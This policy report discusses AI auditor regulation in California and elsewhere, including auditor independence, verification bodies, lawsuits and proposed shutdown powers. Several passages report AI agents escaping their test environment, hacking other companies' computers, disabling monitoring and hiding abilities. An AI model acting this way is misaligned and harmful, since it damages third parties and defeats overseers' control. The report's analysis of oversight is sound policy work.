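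A regulator could choose the auditor. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that private auditors would probably have fewer conflicts of interest if a public body appointed them, though an auditor might still sell other services to the company it audits. The extra bureaucracy could cause delays and reduce the supply of auditors. Private auditors might also get less access than a public body would, and might need security clearances.

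Gujarat also had a regulator willing to shut plants down and legal limits for auditors to check against. The American state laws on advanced models set no such limits. Gujarat's politics were unusually favourable too. 3ie, which helped fund the study, attributes this to the courts' long involvement and to broad agreement, including among industry and auditors, that the old system wasn't working.

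### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first sets up a public register. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of a model's hacking skill would probably not count as one.

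Auditors must tell the agency which standards they apply and why their methods should be trusted. They may not audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not assess systems they helped to build. Individuals may not work on a company's audit if they had a responsible role there in the same subject during the previous 12 months, and they may not seek a job there during the audit. They may join the company right after the audit, although an earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have made them wait 12 months.

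One of AB 1405's most useful provisions requires each audit report to state any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

The law treats accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This makes sense for conflicts of interest, which accountants have regulated for decades, but accountancy rules do little to help an auditor judge whether a model is hiding an ability.

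AB 1405 resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reform that replaced it. Gujarat certified its auditors and could revoke their certification, but they still passed plants that were breaking the law. In California the company still chooses and pays the auditor, because under the law reasonable pay for an audit doesn't by itself impair independence. Nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but a company that paid for a lenient audit is unlikely to report it. New York's hiring law also relied on complaints, and there were only two in two years. Reports are most likely to come from audit firms' employees, whom California protects when they report misconduct. The agency can also adopt further professional standards for auditors, and random rechecks would be a good start.

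### The verifiers, and what legislators removed

The second law, SB 813, lets the state give some auditors a higher status by designating them as independent verification organisations, with expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the measures for doing so. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to publish the application requirements and criteria, so the first designations could come later. In writing the criteria, it must consider whether applicants have expert staff and manage their conflicts of interest. These organisations may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each must report yearly on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

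No company has to hire a verifier. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The version that legislators debated in June was much more ambitious. It would have created a commission to write two tiers of standards for AI systems (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The seven members would have been two people from AI businesses, an academic, one representative each for civil society and workers, the head of the accountancy board and the attorney general.

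| | June 2026 version | Enacted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A seven-member commission | The Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups |
| Standards for AI systems | A minimum tier for compliance with state law, and an advanced tier for systems that substantially exceed it | None written by the state |
| What a verifier assesses | Whether a system meets the advanced tier | The system's risks, using measures the verifier proposes when it applies |
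| Deadline | Commission in place by July 2027 | Requirements and criteria for verifiers by January 2028 |

Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both tiers, a change that the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed in a letter the next day. California will therefore decide who is qualified to assess AI systems but set no standards for the systems to meet. Two verifiers could apply different measures to the same model, and a developer could hire the one whose measures suited it. The minimum tier would have been the more valuable part to keep, because it would have turned vague legal duties into criteria that any auditor could apply.

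After the summer's hacking incidents, the governor shortened the timetable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and open the register by December 2027. It doesn't change the date from which auditors must register.

### The objections and the replies

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups wrote in a letter opposing AB 1405 that today's AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for such complex work. But the groups had also asked for auditors with proper credentials, duties of independence and confidentiality, and consequences for misconduct, so the Assembly committee took the same letter as a reason to create the missing framework through legislation. The committee's argument is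 stronger, since few people will train as auditors for a profession with no rules and no customers.

The Chamber also objected that seven commissioners could not master health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, replied that a standing commission could update its standards, while technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. The committee's analysis suggested more staff, or working groups to draft standards for each field. That would have dealt with most of the problem, because the heads of regulatory agencies seldom write technical rules themselves. The Chamber's complaint about procedure was stronger. The bill didn't specify whether the standards would be advisory or mandatory, or whether the public could comment on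 them first.

The amended bill did not persuade the Business Software Alliance, which considers a state scheme premature and objects that verifiers need no minimum experience, record of past audits or recognised accreditation. It would prefer companies to assess their own risks, which would leave no outside party to check the assessments. OpenAI, which is a member of the alliance, and Anthropic supported both bills, according to MLex (2026).

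A certificate might also shield a company that doesn't deserve protection. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and the state must announce that it endorses no AI system. A developer whose chatbot had injured someone could still show the jury a clean audit, and the injured person's lawyer could answer that the audit did not cover that kind of harm.

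The Business Software Alliance worries that a company without an audit will look careless in court and that audits will become compulsory in practice. It also warns that state designation gives a verifier credibility with courts even if its methods are poor. Both concerns would be easier to answer if someone other than the company picked the auditor. Courts could then reasonably give the audit more weight.

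### How many auditors there are, and who funds them

Hiring tools and online platforms already have auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. Mistakes in New York's published bias audits suggest that the quality of audits is a bigger problem there than the number of auditors. Some audit firms welcome regulation. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, for example, endorsed California's AB 1405 in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025). The bill's register of auditors would make the firm's services easier to sell.

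Only a few organisations can examine the most advanced models in depth, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Auditing may not require many people. If a yearly audit took as much work as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, ten developers would need about 20 full-time auditors. But AI companies want people with the same skills and can pay them more. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that companies may choose from a small group of auditors, and that auditors who lack the knowledge or capacity for rigorous tests may give passes they can't justify. It recommends precisely defined audits and early access for auditors whom the developer did not select.

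Non-profit auditors can refuse fees, but METR, which did so at OpenAI, still depended on the company's free computing credits. A policy framework from Anthropic, quoted by the Assembly committee, suggests using government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Gujarat tested something close to a pooled fund, but a pool would help much less if each developer could still choose its evaluator. According to Stan, Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. They offer another option, since they could advise the AI Office without a developer hiring them.

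Professional standards are at an early stage. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" from 2028, while AB 1405 requires industry standards only where suitable ones are available. In 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It covers the certifiers' competence and impartiality, but not how to find out what a model can do.

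A newer standard, AEF-1, applies to evaluations of the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues say it emphasises independence and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They also want public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to audited companies, and waiting periods when staff move between auditor and client. California's working groups could take up these ideas, but the law requires the groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, which may one day hire the auditors.

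## How disclosure duties turn into binding standards

California will soon decide who may verify AI systems, but it hasn't set a standard they must meet. A legislature can set a limit directly, as New York City's council did for building emissions. Courts, standards bodies and agencies can also turn what companies disclose into binding requirements, sometimes under laws that don't mention AI.

### Suing over a published promise

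Consumer protection law punishes false claims about products, so a company can be held to the figures it publishes. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate in tests on general text, barely better than chance. American law sets no minimum accuracy for such detectors, and a rival that truthfully advertised 53% would not have faced this charge. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

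SB 53 applies the same idea to safety by requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that finding a breach depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom's view that the law "does a little, not enough".

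Promises are easiest to enforce when the company must state a figure. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If a lender's software supplier declares a wrongful-refusal rate of 7.4% and the lender measures 11%, the lender can cite the declared figure in a complaint. It could not check a promise of "industry-leading accuracy" in the same way.

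### Published practice as reasonable care

Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence, and the court will ask whether the company took reasonable care. Published frameworks can help answer that question, because a jury can compare the company's precautions with those its competitors describe. If four of five developers say they test their models' hacking skills only on computers without internet access, the fifth will struggle to explain why its test computers had access.

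An industry can't fully control the standard this way. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

Lawyers already use AI companies' published rules in this way. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son killed himself in April 2025, following long conversations with ChatGPT. In their lawsuit, they compare successive versions of OpenAI's guidelines for its models and allege that the company once told them to refuse to discuss self-harm and later told them to keep the conversation going.

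A verdict in such a case comes after the injury and binds only the parties, although other companies' lawyers will read it. A statutory limit would make later cases much simpler because, under California law, a court presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent.

Legislators can also weaken this link. The June version of SB 813 would have had a commission write safety standards, but it ruled out liability based solely on failing to meet one (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The standards would still have helped auditors and perhaps juries.

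### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by many people.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests and that it broke its own internal policies. Weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.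 He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July. The comparison with other labs is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that common practice is a weak defence if the whole industry was careless.

The suit has already produced information that SB 53 did not. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta had subpoenaed the company on 30 September, and he still accuses it of answering mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

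He also uses OpenAI's candour against it. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents had disabled monitoring, and a research report published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise. A company that reads this may publish less next time, though compulsory reporting would at least give it less room to do so.

The possible penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 81 incidents once per defendant, the total would be $405,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count misleading statements instead. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each, and the company still owed $302 million after an appeals court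 reduced the total.

The court order that Bonta wants could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI from testing hacking skill on machines with any internet connection. That would be a precise standard, but it would bind only OpenAI. Getting the order could also take a long time. A nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against former makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

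### Europe's wait for its standards

Companies would rather know what counts as reasonable before anyone gets hurt. The AI Act's harmonised standards are meant to provide that guidance, but following a standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard that sets only a procedure can protect a poor model. Suppose the standard on accuracy requires the lender's supplier to choose a suitable metric, test the model on recent applicants and record the result. The supplier does all of this and finds that the model wrongly refuses 11% of creditworthy applicants. An authority that considers 11% too high would then have to show that the model isn't accurate enough even though the supplier followed the standard.

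The supplier of a credit-scoring model assesses the model's conformity itself. Makers of facial recognition and other biometric systems normally need an outside certifier, but they may assess themselves if they have applied the harmonised standards. Companies supply many of the experts who write these standards, and a weak standard could both make a biometric product look compliant and remove the only outside check on it.

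In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first public consultation on a draft, covering quality management, opened in October 2025. Companies complained that they couldn't prepare for the duties, which were due to start in August 2026, because nobody had written the details.

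The EU then postponed the start of these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Late voluntary standards had delayed a binding law by 16 months. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, and the Commission may write its own "common specifications" to fill a gap.

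For general-purpose models, following the code of practice helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but only following a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of conformity.

### Agency rules and approval before release

A legislature can also set a broad duty and let an agency write the details, which the agency can later revise without a new statute. In 2020, Californians approved a privacy law that required a new agency to write rules on automated decisions. The agency finished the rules in September 2025, after publishing drafts and answering comments. From January 2027, businesses that use automated decision software for important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must notify people and often let them opt out.

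The rules took almost five years, and the agency narrowed them during that time. They now cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so employers may be able to avoid them as they avoid New York City's hiring law.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make rules, but legislators replaced that power with a requirement that the Department of Technology send them recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California therefore needs a new bill for every correction, even one as small as widening the definition of an incident.

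Approval before release is stricter because the burden of proof is on the company. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker first ran a trial that enrolled 900 patients. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients who didn't need a referral. Both results exceeded the targets set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%.

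Requiring approval also puts the burden of an inconclusive test on the developer. In the earlier cyberattack example, a model completed 18 of 100 tasks, which is too close to the 20% limit to prove whether it complies. Under an approval system, the model would stay off the market until someone ran more tests.

AI developers update their products much more often than most medical device makers do. The Food and Drug Administration lets device makers get planned updates approved in advance. That approach might work for routine changes to a language model, but not for a surprising jump in ability. Requiring approval before release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI was using internally. For the most advanced models, a rule has to apply before internal use as well.

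### The governor's order and the agency's report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wanted more evidence. On 18 September 2026 he asked for several of its measures again. The State of California's order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether four changes were feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' offices for regular audits
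- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for shutting down a model, with regular tests of whether it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include losses of control like those of the summer

The agency's report, published on 18 November with advice from four outside experts, went beyond the questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report mainly recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. The state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

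This would correct SB 53's main weakness, which is that each developer chooses its own danger threshold. But the official summary doesn't specify the baseline. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, reports that the state standards would refer to national and international ones. If those mostly describe procedures, as the EU's accuracy standard probably will, California could mandate procedures without setting a limit on risk.

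The report is more specific about auditors. It recommends that the state license them, with the power to revoke a licence for lack of independence or skill, and consider assigning them to developers itself. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they examine. The report also recommends a surcharge on auditors' fees to help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. This seems counterproductive, because it would add more to the price of a long, thorough audit than to that of a short one.

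The reactions collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) are all favourable, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes in his that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these choices strongly affect an auditor's honesty.

### What AB 1 would change

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The bill rewrites SB 53 instead of adding a separate law. Bauer-Kahan (2026) describes the main provisions, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill, also describes the new threshold for a model's size.

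| | SB 53 | November report | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations, from companies with over $500 million in revenue | Heavy spending on AI research should be enough, whatever the revenue | Models above 10^25 operations, from companies spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
| Duty to limit risk | Follow the company's own framework | Meet baseline standards set by the state | Assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
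| Outside check | None | Licensed verifiers at every stage | Evaluators assigned by the state, working inside the company |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
| Emergency power | None | Order an immediate shutdown | Order a company to contain an incident, disclose information, or suspend training, use or release |

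The lower computing threshold could raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen, according to Epoch AI's count from May, which doesn't account for the spending test. Measuring a company's size by its research spending also makes sense, because a new company can train a dangerous model long before it earns $500 million.

The new incident deadline would have made little difference to what the public learned about Hugging Face, since OpenAI announced its role on the day it identified its models. The deadline might not have brought the news forward either, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. The wider definition of an incident would matter more, because it is meant to cover the summer's losses of control, and OpenAI had kept more than fifty of its own from the public.

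AB 1 would do the most in the earlier example, where a developer's new model completes 25% of a set of cyberattack tasks and its framework promises an outside test at 20%. AB 1's evaluators would already be on site and could see the result, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could suspend the model if it judged the situation an emergency. But Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions no fixed limit on risk, so officials judging case by case might suspend one developer's model at 25% but not a competitor's at 28%.

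Using that much discretion well also requires expertise. The Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and in August it concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable. With the power to shut down a model used by millions of people, it could do a lot of damage by acting on a false alarm, and perhaps more by responding too slowly to a real emergency.

A companion bill, SB 27, is closer to New York's building law because it would limit the same quantity it requires developers to report. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would report each month how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then cap the computing used for frontier research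 and development, and developers would also have to devote a minimum share to reducing risk.

Suppose a developer reports using 50% of its computing for research, 45% for customers and 5% for reducing risk, and the law requires 10% for reducing risk. An inspector could easily see that 5% is below the minimum, but would find it harder to check whether the 5% is accurate. A meter can record how much computing the developer uses, but somebody has to decide whether a training run that makes a model both safer and more capable counts as research or as risk reduction. The developer will have a reason to choose whichever label helps it comply.

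Neither bill is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house agreed to treat it as urgent.

### Whether reports or incidents caused the change

SB 53's supporters expected it to supply evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* describes this as how the law would avoid the dilemma of acting too early or too late. AB 1 arrived less than a year after SB 53 took effect, but the incidents that summer explain its timing much better than evidence from SB 53 does.

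The order cites as its reasons apparent attempts to build bioweapons with AI, industry leaders' calls for slower development, and agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It cites no finding from a report filed under SB 53. The state had decided that the most important incident didn't have to be reported, and the first public overview of reportable incidents isn't due until January 2027. People learned about the attacks from the victims, journalists, METR and the companies' voluntary accounts.

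But an attack alone wasn't enough. Legislators removed the state-written standards from SB 813 on 24 August, more than a month after OpenAI had admitted its role. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes public alarm in early September, before the order, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". Amodei then called for a slowdown, and other industry leaders agreed. Newsom was also widely expected to run for president and could contrast himself with President Trump, who dismissed those calls as a conspiracy.

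The move towards outside checks had begun before Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Amodei had called for mandatory testing in June, Illinois had enacted a yearly audit requirement on 6 July, and California's bills on auditors were already well advanced. Without the incidents, California would probably still have moved towards audits, but there is little sign it would have considered emergency shutdowns or limits on AI research so soon.

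SB 53 mainly helped with the drafting of AB 1. It had already defined a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, required companies to write frameworks that verifiers could check, and assigned a state agency to receive incident reports, so AB 1 could amend these provisions instead of starting from nothing. The July attack also showed which clause had failed. Legislators learned more from that attack, which the law missed, than from any report the law is publicly known to have produced.

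Since January, developers have had to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Officials may have found something alarming in them, though nothing in the public record suggests that they did. From what is known, California acted because of a shock rather than the reports, though its reporting law helped it respond quickly.

### When a reporting duty counts as compelled speech

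The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. Courts usually let a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a product, such as a calorie count. If a state makes a company express an opinion, courts may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that it has a compelling reason and has burdened speech as little as possible, and few laws meet this test.

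California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found the reporting provisions probably unconstitutional because they made companies reveal their views on contentious political subjects. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, but the duty to publish terms of service remained in force.

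Less than three weeks before that ruling, the same court had upheld a block on a California requirement to assess how online products might harm children. Those assessments would have stayed confidential, but the court still treated them as compelled speech. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has since repealed that law and replaced it with a similar but stricter one.

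These rulings threaten some AI reports more than others. The amount of computing a company uses, or the number of agents that escaped its control, is a fact much like a calorie count. A company's opinion on whether its model might contribute to mass deaths looks more like the children's assessments. California could answer that whether a model can help build a weapon is a technical question rather than a political one, and that preventing mass deaths is about as compelling a reason as a state can have. This is a good argument, but a court might still prefer a narrower duty.

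xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the law on training data, adds a claim about property. The company sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms.

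The refusal offers only limited reassurance for disclosure, because AB 2013 asks for so little detail that a company can comply without revealing much. A law that let a novelist check whether a developer used her book would be more useful, but it would also give xAI a more specific trade secret to claim. Confidential filing with a regulator avoids most of the trade-secret problem but not the speech problem, as the ruling on children's assessments shows.

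An order to run a test, disconnect a computer or shut down a model mainly regulates conduct. Companies can challenge it on other grounds, but their First Amendment case is much weaker. A binding limit may therefore be easier to defend in an American court than the detailed report meant to lead to it.

### A federal law that overrides the states

For three years after enactment, the draft Great American AI Act would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek. The bipartisan discussion draft hadn't been introduced in Congress by early December. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, states couldn't enforce such laws until mid-2030, and AB 1 might never take effect.

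General laws would probably survive, since they don't specifically regulate model development. On that reading, California could continue its suit against OpenAI, Illinois could still enforce its ban on discriminatory hiring software, and injured people could still sue for negligence. But the states would lose the tools meant to prevent harm, leaving them with slow ones that work after it has occurred.

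The draft would also license verifiers, so it might create a national supply of auditors with the same qualifications. This could be better than separate registers in California, Connecticut and Virginia, the three states that WilmerHale lists as having adopted such schemes. But if Congress licensed verifiers without setting a minimum standard for what they check, it would repeat the gap in SB 813 nationwide and stop any state from filling it.

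A federal override of state AI laws is far from certain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can inform a federal law. An override in 2027 would cut that experience short just as the state began to fix the problems it had found.

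### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The AI industry is divided on what the federal government should do. WilmerHale reports that executives from leading AI companies met Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed much stricter legislation for the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing; place evaluators inside companies; set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and slow the pace at the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

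One of the speed limits Amodei suggests would legally require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This standard is enforceable because an inspector could compare the date a model was ready with the date researchers first used it, though "much stronger" would need an equally precise definition. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

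David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry controls its own regulation for private benefit, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off.

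This answers the charge for small companies but not for the next competitor. Suppose that hosting evaluators and running the required tests costs $5 million a year. That is 5% of the research budget of a lab that has just passed AB 1's $100 million threshold, but 0.05% for a lab spending $10 billion. A limit on computing growth could also preserve the current ranking if it let every company grow at the same rate. Duties that increase gradually with a company's spending would reduce the largest companies' advantage, as would a cap that applied to the most capable models and let others catch up.

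Companies can also capture a rule after it passes, through the people who apply it. An evaluator who spends a year inside a lab may start to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. AB 1 would have the state choose the evaluators, so a lab couldn't hire a lenient one. The state would still have to pay evaluators well enough and rotate them often enough that a good reference from the lab didn't matter much to them.
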